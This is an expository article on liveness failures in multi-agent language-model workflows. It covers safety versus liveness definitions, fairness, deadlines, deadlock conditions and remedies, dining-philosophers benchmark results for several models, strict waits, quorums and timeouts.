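# Liveness failures in multi-agent workflows: stalls, deadlock and exhausted retry budgets

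## What safety and liveness mean, and how an agent workflow is built

A multi-agent workflow is a program that divides a task among several agents, each of which runs on a large language model and can read messages, reason in text and call other software. Such a program can fail by doing something it should never do, like merging untested code or paying an invoice twice. It can also fail by never finishing, even if it breaks no rule. Computer scientists call this a liveness failure. They encountered it in operating systems and network protocols decades before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from those fields.

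### The parts of a workflow

Suppose a software team repairs bugs with a workflow of this kind. A planner reads the bug report and splits the repair into sub-tasks. One worker, the editor, changes the program, and another, the tester, writes and runs the tests. A reviewer then reads the patch and writes a report. The report goes to a gate, a check that a result must pass before the workflow may advance. This gate merges the patch only if the report refers to exactly the bytes in the patch. The team allows thirty minutes for the whole job.

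In one run both workers need the test database, a shared resource that only one of them can use at a time, so the tester waits until the editor releases it. The tester then makes a tool call (a request to outside software) to run the test suite. It gets no response, and after five minutes the timeout expires, so the workflow stops waiting and counts the call as failed. The tester tries again. Its retry budget, the limit on what a step may use after failures, allows three attempts. The third attempt works, the tests pass and the reviewer approves. But while the reviewer was reading, the editor tidied a comment in the patch, so the report describes an older version and the gate rejects it. The reviewer starts over, and the thirty minutes run out. No untested code went in, the two workers never used the database at once, and no mismatched report got past the gate, but the bug was not fixed.

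The orchestrator is the component that hands out sub-tasks, tracks them and collects the results. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models it as a function that turns a user's request into a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of sub-tasks connected by arrows that show which ones need the results of others, with no loops. In this model, agents reach tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and delegate to each other through Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol. One agent may have to wait for another at any arrow in the graph.

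Workflow frameworks offer several ways to limit a loop. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), which presents a formal calculus for composing agents, identifies six ways of ending a loop in 663 configuration files from GitHub. These include a cap on iterations (86 files), a cap on conversation rounds, and a search for an agreed phrase in the model's output. A group chat with no cap on turns or rounds and no closing phrase has no way to end its loop.

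The bug-repair story is invented, but a real system has come close to it. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding workflow with a controller, a worker, a reviewer and a "State Gateway", the only component that may advance the official record of the job. Each run had 1,800 seconds. None of the 19 runs that could be scored reached the final acknowledged state, although 7 of the 19 patches passed an independent test of correctness. This shows that a workflow can produce correct work and still fail to finish. The rate should not be generalized far, because the study is exploratory and covers one version of one system, and the researchers cut the planned trial short after interim results were visible.

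### Lamport's distinction and its exact form

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a safety property as one "which states that something will not happen" and a liveness property as one which "states that something must happen". He was generalizing from single-process programs, for which Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove that a program never stops with a wrong answer and, separately, that it stops. As Lamport later recalled, few programs with many processes are supposed to stop, so he needed broader notions of what a program may do and what it must eventually do.

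The definitions in use today come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a run that halts counts as one that repeats its last state forever. A property is simply a set of runs, the ones that satisfy it. Write $S^*$ for the finite sequences of states, $S^\omega$ for the infinite ones, and $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of the run $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

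$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

In words: every run outside $P$ has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. If the workflow merges unreviewed code at step 40, nothing it does from step 41 onwards changes the fact. $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\ \ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

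When $P$ is a liveness property, any finite sequence of steps can be continued in a way that satisfies $P$. For example, a workflow that has produced no result by step 40 might still produce one at step 41.

In the second formula, the continuation $\beta$ may be any sequence of states, including sequences that the workflow's code could never produce. A log alone therefore never proves a liveness failure. Someone who knows the code may well be able to infer from the same log that no result will ever come, as Lamport points out in *Session 9 Liveness*, a chapter of his online tutorial.

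Most properties people want from a workflow combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ contain every run except those in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. The runs in both $\bar P$ and $L$ are exactly the runs in $P$. If $L$ were not a liveness property, some finite prefix of a run would have all its continuations outside $L$, and therefore in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. Removing those continuations from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains $P$, which contradicts the choice of $\bar P$.

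This decomposition can be applied to the requirement "the workflow ends with a correct result". A run that is still working could still end correctly, so $\bar P$ contains every run that does not end with a wrong result, including one that works forever. $L$ contains every run that ends, whether its result is right or wrong. The requirement therefore splits into "never end with a wrong result" and "end", which are again Floyd's two properties.

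Distinguishing safety from liveness is useful because they require different proofs. To prove safety, one finds a condition that holds at the start and shows that every step preserves it. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of unfinished sub-tasks. If a reviewer can send work back, that number can rise again, so it is no longer enough to prove liveness.

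### The system that refuses everything

A system can satisfy its safety properties without making progress. If the gate in the bug-repair workflow rejects every report, no untested code will ever reach the main branch. Lamport's tutorial has an older form of this example, in which the rule that two processes never occupy a critical section at once holds trivially if no process ever enters. Hillel Wayne, writing about the specification language TLA+, gives the example of a clock that stops ticking but still satisfies all its safety properties.

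The reason is visible in the safety condition that Zhao and colleagues set for their gateway. In simplified notation it reads:

$$\text{accepted}(m)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{up-to-date}(m)\ \wedge\ \text{permitted}(m)\ \wedge\ \text{matching}(m)$$

Under the safety rule, if the gateway accepts a change to some version of the record, then that version is current, the change is authorized, and the identities of the job, the patch, the report and the rest all match. A gateway that accepts nothing satisfies this rule, because an "if-then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The same is true of any rule of the form "never do X", where X is something the system itself does. The starting state contains no X, so a system that stays in that state forever never breaks the rule. Zhao and colleagues note that a control plane that rejects every request would be useless, so they score liveness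 separately.

A system that refuses every request can still satisfy a liveness requirement. For example, one of the liveness properties Allegrini and colleagues propose is that every user request eventually gets a final response, which a system can meet by always answering "no". An iteration cap has the same weakness, since it guarantees that a loop stops but not that it succeeds. The requirement has to specify the result itself as the good thing that must eventually happen.

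Much of the formal work on agents has so far focused on safety. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) introduces an architecture in which a supervising agent checks every change of state against global rules, and defers liveness to a follow-up paper. *Agentproof* (2026) is a tool that extracts the workflow graph from the source code and checks safety properties on it before the workflow runs, largely by working out which states are reachable. Starting with safety is sensible because any violation of a safety property shows up in a finite sequence of steps, which a program can search for. But safety checks alone don't catch an agent that refuses every action.

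Safety rules can also leave a workflow with no way to finish. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, calls a safety property and a liveness property "machine closed" as a pair if every finite run that obeys the safety property can be continued so that it satisfies both. In his example of a pair that is not machine closed, the safety property requires a number to start at 1 and change only through multiplication by an integer from 2 to 7, and the liveness property requires it to be odd infinitely often. The rules allow multiplication by 2, but the number is even from then on, so the liveness property can no longer be satisfied. An agent workflow gets stuck in the same way if its gate requires confirmation from one particular reviewer session and that session has crashed, because no permitted step can then lead to a result, even though every earlier step followed the rules.

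### Fairness

Liveness proofs need assumptions about scheduling that safety proofs don't. Lamport's 1977 paper describes a producer that puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer that takes them out. The producer must never add to a full buffer, and the consumer must never take from an empty one. If the scheduler runs only the producer, it fills the buffer and then checks for room forever. The safety property holds, but the consumer never receives a message. Lamport didn't have to exclude such runs from his safety proof, but he noted that a liveness proof must. Liveness proofs exclude them by using fairness assumptions.

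Fairness assumptions come in two main strengths. Under weak fairness, a step that stays possible without interruption eventually happens. Under strong fairness, a step that keeps becoming possible eventually happens, even if it becomes impossible in between. If the editor in the bug-repair workflow keeps taking and releasing the database while the tester waits, the database is free infinitely often but never for good. The tester can then wait forever under weak fairness, but not under strong fairness. In Lamport's tutorial, an automatic checker finds such a run for a simple lock.

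An even more basic assumption, called progress, is that a system that can take a step will eventually take one. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2019), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, observe that no interesting liveness property holds without it, and that authors mostly leave it unstated because ordinary implementations almost always satisfy it. In their definitions, they also assume that any step that starts will finish. That assumption is much less safe for calls to a language model over a network, so whoever writes the orchestrator has to ensure that each call ends, for instance with a timeout.

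### Deadlines

The requirement "the workflow ends with a correct result" sets no time limit. Adding "within thirty minutes" formally makes it a safety property, because once thirty minutes have passed without a result, the finite log shows that the requirement failed, and no continuation can repair it. Lamport makes the same point with a deadline of a billion years. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, makes the general point that an eventual response is a classical liveness property, whereas a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety.

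A system that refuses every action satisfies safety properties that forbid its own actions, but it can still violate one that sets a deadline, because it cannot stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. One of their example policies requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If no delivery has followed a request, the policy still holds after three ticks, but the fourth breaks it, and a monitor that can only halt the system cannot prevent this.

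Every experiment stops at some point, so it measures bounded liveness, meaning whether the wanted thing happened before a stated deadline or within a stated budget. Zhao and colleagues call liveness an empirical objective, not a proved guarantee, and measure it as the share of eligible runs that reach final acknowledgement. A result of zero out of 19 in half an hour doesn't show what the same system would do in three hours.

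Engineers usually care about bounded liveness. *From Liveness to Promptness* notes that designers who write "eventually" in temporal logic tend to mean "within some number of steps that I have not fixed". The unbounded notion is still useful because a missed deadline looks the same whether a run is stuck or slow. If the design of a workflow shows that it can never finish from a certain state, a bigger budget wastes money, while a run that needed thirty-one minutes would have benefited from a deadline two minutes later. Whatever the formal classification, it also makes sense to treat a missed deadline as a matter of bounded liveness and keep the word "violation" for things like merging untested code, since the two kinds of failure have almost no remedies in common.

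### Deadlock freedom

Deadlock is similarly hard to classify. Suppose the editor holds the database and waits for a test account, while the tester holds the account and waits for the database. Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties, because deadlock is a definite state that the run enters at a definite moment. A search through reachable states can therefore find it. But deadlock is a problem only because it stops the work.

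Lamport's tutorial discusses a different condition that is also called deadlock freedom: whenever some process is trying to enter the critical section, some process must then or later be inside it. He finds the name confusing because the condition also rules out processes that stay busy without any of them getting in. This condition is a liveness property and is stronger than the absence of a deadlocked state. When a framework's developers promise deadlock freedom, it is worth checking which condition they mean.

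*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language in which a developer specifies the whole pattern of messages between agents, and a procedure that derives each agent's program from that pattern. The resulting workflow is free of deadlock by construction, so its agents cannot end up waiting for each other in a circle. It can still wait forever on a model call that never returns, because the paper leaves such calls, and the timeouts they would require, to future work.

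### Five ways of not finishing

The terms for these failures overlap in ordinary use. They are easier to keep apart with fixed meanings:

- A stall is any run that stops advancing towards its goal before reaching it, whatever the cause.
- A deadlock is a state in which each agent of a group waits for something only another agent of the group can provide.
- A livelock is continued activity by agents that brings the task no closer to completion.
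- Starvation means that one agent or task never gets a resource because others keep taking it.
- Retry-budget exhaustion is a stall in which the budget runs out before the step succeeds.

"Stall" is the umbrella term, and it also covers cases that fit none of the narrower terms, such as a single agent waiting for a message that got lost. A group of agents cannot be in deadlock and livelock at the same moment, because deadlocked agents do nothing while livelocked agents are busy, but it can alternate between doing nothing and being busy. If the editor and the tester both time out, release what they hold and grab it again in the same order, they deadlock briefly, many times over, and the run as a whole is a livelock. A workflow can be healthy while one agent starves, as long as nothing depends on that agent. Retry-budget exhaustion describes how a run ended but not why, since a livelock, a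 string of timeouts or a gate that rejects correct work can each use up the same three attempts.

The literature does not always distinguish deadlock from livelock. Allegrini and colleagues use "circular delegation and deadlock" to describe agent A delegating a task to agent B and B delegating it back, indefinitely. This is a deadlock if each agent then waits for the other's answer, but a livelock if the task keeps going round. A detector that looks for idle agents will miss the livelock.

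### Safety properties and harm

"Safety" in this technical sense is much narrower than what people usually mean by AI safety. The paper by Allegrini and colleagues uses both senses. In its introduction, safety means preventing an agent's actions from having harmful consequences, such as a bad trade. A few paragraphs later, it describes a safety property which guarantees that the agent that executes investments does not act before another agent has calculated the risk.

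Their running example is a financial planner with $1,000 to invest. Suppose the planning agent miscalculates the risk, and the investing agent waits for the calculation, makes the purchase and reports back within seconds. The workflow has followed every stated rule and stayed live, but the user has lost the money. If the purchase had stalled, the user would still have the $1,000. But a stalled transfer of this month's rent could cost the same user a good deal, even if no agent had broken a rule.

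## Deadlock between agents that hold what others need

Two agents and two files are enough for a deadlock. Suppose the bug-repair team adds a second editor and puts a lock on every file, so that only the agent holding a file's lock may change that file. The first editor locks `billing.py` and the second locks `invoice.py`. The first finds that its change breaks a function call in `invoice.py`, so it requests that lock and waits. Meanwhile, the second needs a new function in `billing.py`, so it requests that lock and waits too. Each editor keeps its lock until its own change is complete, so neither can finish.

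### The four conditions and the wait-for graph

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to exist:

- Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use a resource. Here, only one editor can change a file.
- Hold and wait: agents keep what they have while they wait for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from an agent before it has finished with it.
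- Circular wait: there is a ring of agents in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

An orchestrator can look for the ring by keeping a wait-for graph, which has a node for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs. The first editor's request adds an arrow to the second editor, and the second editor's request adds one back. If there is only one of each resource and the first three conditions hold, a deadlock exists exactly when the graph contains a ring. Coffman and colleagues apply the same test to a graph whose nodes are resources.

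Once each of the two editors had locked its first file and was certain to need the other's, every possible order of steps led to deadlock, even though neither was waiting yet and the graph had no arrows. A detector that checks the graph for a ring therefore finds a deadlock only after it is too late to avoid it.

Agents waiting on each other in a ring may not be deadlocked if some of the resources are interchangeable. Suppose a workflow has two identical test databases and one test account. The editor holds the first database and waits for the account, and the tester holds the account and waits for either database. These two agents form a ring, but a third agent holds the second database and isn't waiting for anything. When the third agent finishes, the tester can take the second database, complete the tests and release the account to the editor.

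Coffman and colleagues give an algorithm for such cases. Let $P_i$ list how many resources of each type agent $i$ holds, $Q_i$ how many more it is requesting, and $W$ how many are free. The algorithm looks for an agent with $Q_i \le W$ for every type, assumes that this agent finishes and returns everything, and updates the free resources:

$$W \leftarrow W + P_i$$

It repeats this until it finds no other agent whose requests can be met. Any remaining agents that hold something are deadlocked. In the example, it clears the third agent, then the tester, then the editor, so none of them is deadlocked.

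### Which condition each remedy removes

A designer can rule out deadlock by preventing at least one of the four conditions. Coffman and colleagues credit J. W. Havender with three ways of doing so: requesting all resources at once, releasing held resources when a request fails, and requesting resources in a fixed order. Agent workflows use these and a few others.

| Remedy | Condition it removes | Cost in an agent workflow |
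|---|---|---|
| A separate copy for each agent | Mutual exclusion | Somebody has to merge the copies |
| Request everything at once | Hold and wait | Agents must know their needs in advance |
| Take turns, a whole task at a time | Hold and wait | No parallel work |
| Preemption | No preemption | Lost or half-finished work |
| Global resource order | Circular wait | A need discovered late may force an agent to release and start again |
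| Symmetry breaking by a fixed rule | Circular wait | Some agents may get less than others |
| Symmetry breaking by random delays | None, but a ring becomes unlikely | Time spent waiting |

With a global order, every agent must lock files in the same order, such as alphabetically. The second editor would then have had to lock `billing.py` before `invoice.py`, and would have waited for it without holding anything the first editor needed. The rule prevents deadlock among any number of agents. In a ring of waiting agents, each would hold one resource and wait for another that comes later in the order. Following the ring back to the first agent would mean that its resource comes later than itself, which is impossible.

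According to a University of Virginia course text, fixed rules of this sort are far more common in practice than the banker's algorithm, which grants a request only if every task could still finish after claiming its declared maximum. Where fixed rules aren't reliable, operating systems more often detect the deadlock, kill a task and restart it.

Killing a task is harder when the task is an agent. In the 1971 paper, preempting a processor is easy because the system only has to save a few registers, while preempting a tape drive may destroy work. Stopping an agent is often more like preempting a tape drive. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that an agent's changes to a running server cluster take effect immediately, so an orchestrator that stops the agent to break a deadlock has no general way to undo them.

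They also tested two-phase locking, a standard database method in which an agent locks each item before reading or changing it and keeps all its locks until its task ends. On ten workloads in which agents competed for shared data, this method produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have running one after another. Agents hold locks for minutes while the model generates text, and they lock many items because they tend to read widely.

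Removing the locks does not solve the problem, since only 13% of trials passed without any coordination. Optimistic control, in which agents work without locks and redo the whole task if something they read has changed, was slower than running the agents one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. *Position* (2026) also argues that locks block for too long and restarts waste too much, because model calls take seconds to minutes while database transactions take microseconds. Lyu and colleagues propose a system that tells an agent when another agent has changed something it relied on, and the agent then repairs its own plan. They report a speedup of 1.4 times with correctness within 5% of serial execution. These results come from the developers' own tests, and the method depends on agents correctly judging which changes matter to them.

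Locks can stall agents without causing a deadlock. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, in which agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three, and that more prompting didn't help. When an agent forgets to release a lock, the others wait for an agent that isn't waiting for anyone, so the wait-for graph has no cycle. Acquiring locks in a global order wouldn't help, but a lock that expires would. Cursor eventually gave each worker its own copy of the code and stopped having workers coordinate with each other.

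### Language models as dining philosophers

The standard puzzle about deadlock goes back to an exam exercise Edsger Dijkstra set in 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to release the other.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the philosophers. At each step a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It sees only its own state and whether the two forks beside it are free. After a meal both forks go back on the table and the philosopher is hungry again. If two philosophers reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. An episode lasts at most 30 timesteps. The default instructions are to avoid deadlock, maximize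 the group's meals and share them fairly.

In simultaneous mode, all five philosophers choose from the same snapshot of the dining table. In sequential mode, they choose one at a time, and each sees the result of earlier moves. The results table gives the share of episodes that the researchers counted as deadlocked, with five philosophers and no messages. The 95% intervals are wide because the first three models had only 20 episodes per condition and the others had 30.

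| Player | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Random moves | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |

In simultaneous mode, every model had a higher deadlock rate than random play, although GPT-5.2's interval overlaps with random play's. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced about half as many meals as random play (0.146 per timestep against 0.303).

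Copies of one model probably deadlock because they tend to reason alike when they are in the same position. In one dining philosophers game with three players, each copy of GPT-5.2 decided to take its right fork first, for the sake of a consistent order, and the three deadlocked at once. A consistent order prevents deadlock when it ranks the forks themselves, because at least one philosopher then has to start with its left fork. If all of them start on the right, each holds a fork that its neighbor needs.

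### Changing the protocol

In February 2026 Hasan and BusiReddyGari presented their results as evidence of a weakness in the models. In the current version of the paper they attribute the deadlocks to the protocol, meaning the rules and messages around the model. Their evidence comes from experiments, nearly all on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which they changed one part of the simultaneous game at a time.

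| Condition (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, five philosophers | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Resource-ordering prompt | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.733 |
| Prompt to vary the timing of grabs | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.275 |
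| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
| Prompt with rules but no goal | 20 | 100.0% (83.9–100.0) | 0.000 |
| Memory of the last three timesteps | 20 | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) | 0.146 |
| Ten philosophers | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.111 |

With one round of messages, Gemini's deadlock rate barely changed and GPT-5.2's rose from 25% to 65%. When all the philosophers announce their plans at once, they have the same problem as when they all grab a fork at once. Having several rounds before anyone moves lets them respond to each other's plans, but it takes four to five times as many model calls per episode.

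The resource-ordering prompt adds no overhead. It numbers the philosophers from 0 to 4 and includes instructions for even-numbered philosophers to take their right fork first and odd-numbered philosophers their left. Philosophers 0 and 1 then share the same first fork, as do 2 and 3. Only three different forks can be anyone's first, so at most three philosophers can be holding one fork and waiting for another, while a circular deadlock requires all five to be doing so.

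When two philosophers compete for a first fork, the lower-numbered one always gets it and the other waits empty-handed. Over 30 timesteps, these rules give philosophers 0 and 4 six meals each, philosopher 2 ten meals, and philosophers 1 and 3 none. The total of 22 meals is 0.733 per timestep, and the split scores 0.409 on the benchmark's fairness scale, where 1 means equal shares. Both figures match the published averages, which show no variation between episodes. So the prompt that did best on deadlock and on meals for a table of five seems to have starved two philosophers in every episode. The prompt and the tie-break together cause this, and a lock that served waiting agents in order of arrival would avoid it.

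The result for ten philosophers is the hardest to apply to real workflows. Llama 4 Maverick's deadlock rate also fell with ten, from 76.7% to 16.7%. But each added philosopher brings another fork, and deadlock requires everyone at the table to be waiting in a ring, which becomes harder to form as the table grows. Agents added to a workflow with one test database have to share that database. Cursor's twenty agents shared one lock, and the extra agents mostly waited.

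### How far the protocol explains the deadlocks

The experiments suggest that a better protocol can nearly eliminate deadlock for a model that otherwise deadlocks in nine games out of ten. The choice of model also appears to matter, since the intervals for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash don't overlap under the same default protocol. The prompt changes and multi-round discussions were tested only on Gemini, so the study doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 or Grok 4.1 would respond as strongly.

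The prompts also supply much of the solution. One gives a complete rule for who grabs which fork. Another explains that deadlock occurs if everybody grabs at the same time and suggests waiting a turn or two. Hasan and BusiReddyGari say the prompt about predicting neighbours specifies no coordination rule, but it too advises the philosopher to consider waiting if everyone is likely to grab at once. Gemini could follow a good protocol when given one but rarely devised one under the default prompt, and devising a protocol is also a capability.

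This matters less for an engineer who controls the workflow, because the engineer can supply the rule. The rule is safer in the software that grants the locks than in the prompt. Coffman and colleagues distinguished constraints built into a system, which no task can violate, from conventions that programs are expected to follow, and a prompt is a convention. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%, whereas a lock manager that refuses out-of-order requests prevents a circular wait from forming.

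### Deadlocks, time-outs and too much waiting

*DPBench* declares a deadlock and ends the episode as soon as every philosopher is hungry and holds exactly one fork. Any philosopher could still put its fork down on the next move. The assumption that none would may often be right, but ending the episode leaves it untested. If one philosopher released its fork, a neighbour could eat. If all five released their forks and then grabbed the same side again, the result would be a livelock. The simultaneous rates therefore measure how often the philosophers complete a ring, which may differ from how often they would stay stuck in it.

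The benchmark also counts some time-outs as deadlocks, which explains why Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of sequential games while GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and even random play never did. Hasan and BusiReddyGari found in the action logs that Claude spent about 36% of its moves waiting in the episodes counted as deadlocks, compared with about 11% for Gemini in its deadlock-free episodes. In the episodes that reached the time limit, no philosopher held two forks or released one, and they alternated between waiting and reaching for forks they couldn't have.

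These games had not reached the circular wait, so in the terms used here they stalled without a deadlock. If nobody holds two forks and not everybody holds one, at least one of the five forks is free, and somebody could have picked it up. A global order would not have helped, because there was no circular wait to break. The paper's suggested remedies are a prompt that discourages waiting or a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more varied. A model that completes the circular wait by picking up forks too readily would need nearly the opposite. A single "deadlock rate" that combines stalls and deadlocks can lead an engineer to the wrong remedy, which is a good reason to count time-outs separately.

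### Newer models

Newer models have since superseded all five in *DPBench*. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested a later group in June. Each episode had five rounds, and in each round the philosophers moved one at a time in a shuffled order, seeing the current state of their two forks. Here a deadlock means only that every philosopher holds exactly one fork. With five philosophers and 30 episodes per model, the results were:

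| Model | Deadlock | Average meals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10.0% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 1.4 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 0.5 |

The meal counts are calculated from the published throughput. A meal takes three moves (two grabs and eating). Each philosopher had five moves, enough for only one meal, so a table could finish at most five meals.

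These rates can't be compared with the earlier ones to measure progress, because the turn order, the length of the game and the definition of deadlock all changed. They do show that newer models still deadlock and that taking turns move by move is a weak remedy. A philosopher keeps its fork between turns, so all four of Coffman's conditions can still hold. The last philosopher can see the table and avoid completing the circular wait, but nothing forces it to. Newer versions have since replaced the four commercial models in this group as well.

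Mistral-Small stalled in a way that a deadlock count would miss. It deadlocked less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, but none of its philosophers ever ate. The study's scoring formula gives a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, so Mistral-Small averaged 0.827, compared with 0.454 for GPT-5.4. In a smaller experiment, the software could not parse any of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's moves. No philosopher picked up a fork, so no circular wait could form, and the model scored 1.0 in every condition.

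## Strict waits for messages and approvals that never arrive

A workflow can stop even when no two agents are competing for the same resource. Suppose the reviewer in the bug-repair workflow crashes just before it sends its report. The gate keeps waiting for the report, and no other agent can write it. This is a strict wait, a step that cannot proceed until a particular message, result or approval arrives, with no alternative path. As with the locks that Cursor's agents failed to release, the wait-for graph contains no cycle for a deadlock detector to find.

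A strict wait is often coded as a blocking receive, which takes the next message from a channel and pauses the agent if the channel is empty. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for designing and checking the messages between agents. In this system, sending always succeeds and receiving blocks, so an agent can send a request to another agent that has already quit, get no error, and wait forever for the answer.

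People can cause the same stall. Suppose a human must approve any change to payment code, but the orchestrator posts its requests in a chat channel that nobody reads anymore. A time limit would end the wait, but the designer still has to decide what happens if nobody replies. Treating silence as approval could let unapproved code reach the main branch, which the rule was meant to prevent, while treating it as refusal would uphold the rule but leave the bug unfixed. Passing the request to a second person keeps the rule and gives the fix another chance of approval.

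### Joins and quorums

A join is a step that waits for several parallel branches of work. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, Anthropic's research system had to wait for all its sub-agents to finish before moving on. The company wanted to lift this restriction but still had to solve problems with coordination and error handling.

A join over many workers fails much more often than any one of them. If eight workers each finish with probability 0.98, and their failures are independent, the probability that all eight finish is

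$$0.98^8 \approx 0.851$$

A quorum is a join that needs only some of the workers. If any seven of the eight are enough, the workflow can also proceed in the runs where exactly one worker fails:

$$0.98^8 + 8 \times 0.98^7 \times 0.02 \approx 0.990$$

The share of runs that stall at the join falls from 14.9% to 1.0%. If the join waited for every worker, each worker would have to finish 99.87% of the time to match that 1.0% rate.

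The benefit of a quorum depends on how independently the workers fail. Suppose all eight workers call the same model provider, which is down 2% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong. Each worker still finishes with probability 0.98, but they now all fail together. Either join then succeeds in 98% of runs, so the quorum provides no benefit.

Quorums also save time when no agent fails. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 as they discussed problems in rounds. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the fastest model took 5.8 seconds per round, the median one 29.4 and the slowest 370.6. Waiting for any two of the three would have taken 29.4 seconds instead of 370.6. Dropping the slowest model in advance wouldn't have worked, because it wasn't always the same one. On the easier GSM8K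 problems, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%.

The loss from going ahead without the eighth result depends on how the workflow divided the work. If all eight workers answered the same question, the workflow loses one vote. But if each worker searched a different folder for a security flaw, one folder remains unsearched, and it may well be the largest or most complex one, since such folders often make workers late. It is then usually better to give the folder to another worker. With one independent second attempt per worker, all eight would finish in 99.7% of runs.

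Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, point out that one slow agent can delay a whole team if a central agent has fixed who does what. Agents that pick their own tasks can work around a slow one, but they spend more effort coordinating and are more likely to overwrite each other's files.

Even when all the workers answer the same question, a workflow that waits only for a quorum can stop too early. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, and 13 is correct. A workflow that stops at two matching answers accepts 17. If the agents first read each other's reasoning, one of them corrects its mistake and the majority becomes 13. The effect of this exchange depends on the model. On 100 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer 64 times after such an exchange and its accuracy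 rose from 43% to 79%, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one answer.

The paper's protocol, Aegean, therefore waits until an agreement has proved stable before it cancels the remaining agents. Its reported latency is 1.2 to 20 times lower than that of existing methods, with answer quality within 2.5%. All four benchmarks consist of questions that every agent can answer alone, so the results provide little evidence about workflows that divide a task among agents.

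### What a timeout can establish

A timeout ends a strict wait, but it shows only that no message arrived before the deadline. The other agent may have crashed, may still be working normally, or may have sent an answer that hasn't arrived yet. In an asynchronous system, where a step or a message can take any length of time, no deadline can reliably distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one.

In practice, a designer who lengthens a timeout will wrongly declare fewer workers dead but leave the workflow idle for longer after a real crash. A one-minute timeout would have been ample for the GSM8K rounds, where the slowest model took 15.2 seconds, but far too short for a model that takes 370.6 seconds on AIME. A worker wrongly declared dead can also do damage, because it may keep editing files after its replacement has started.

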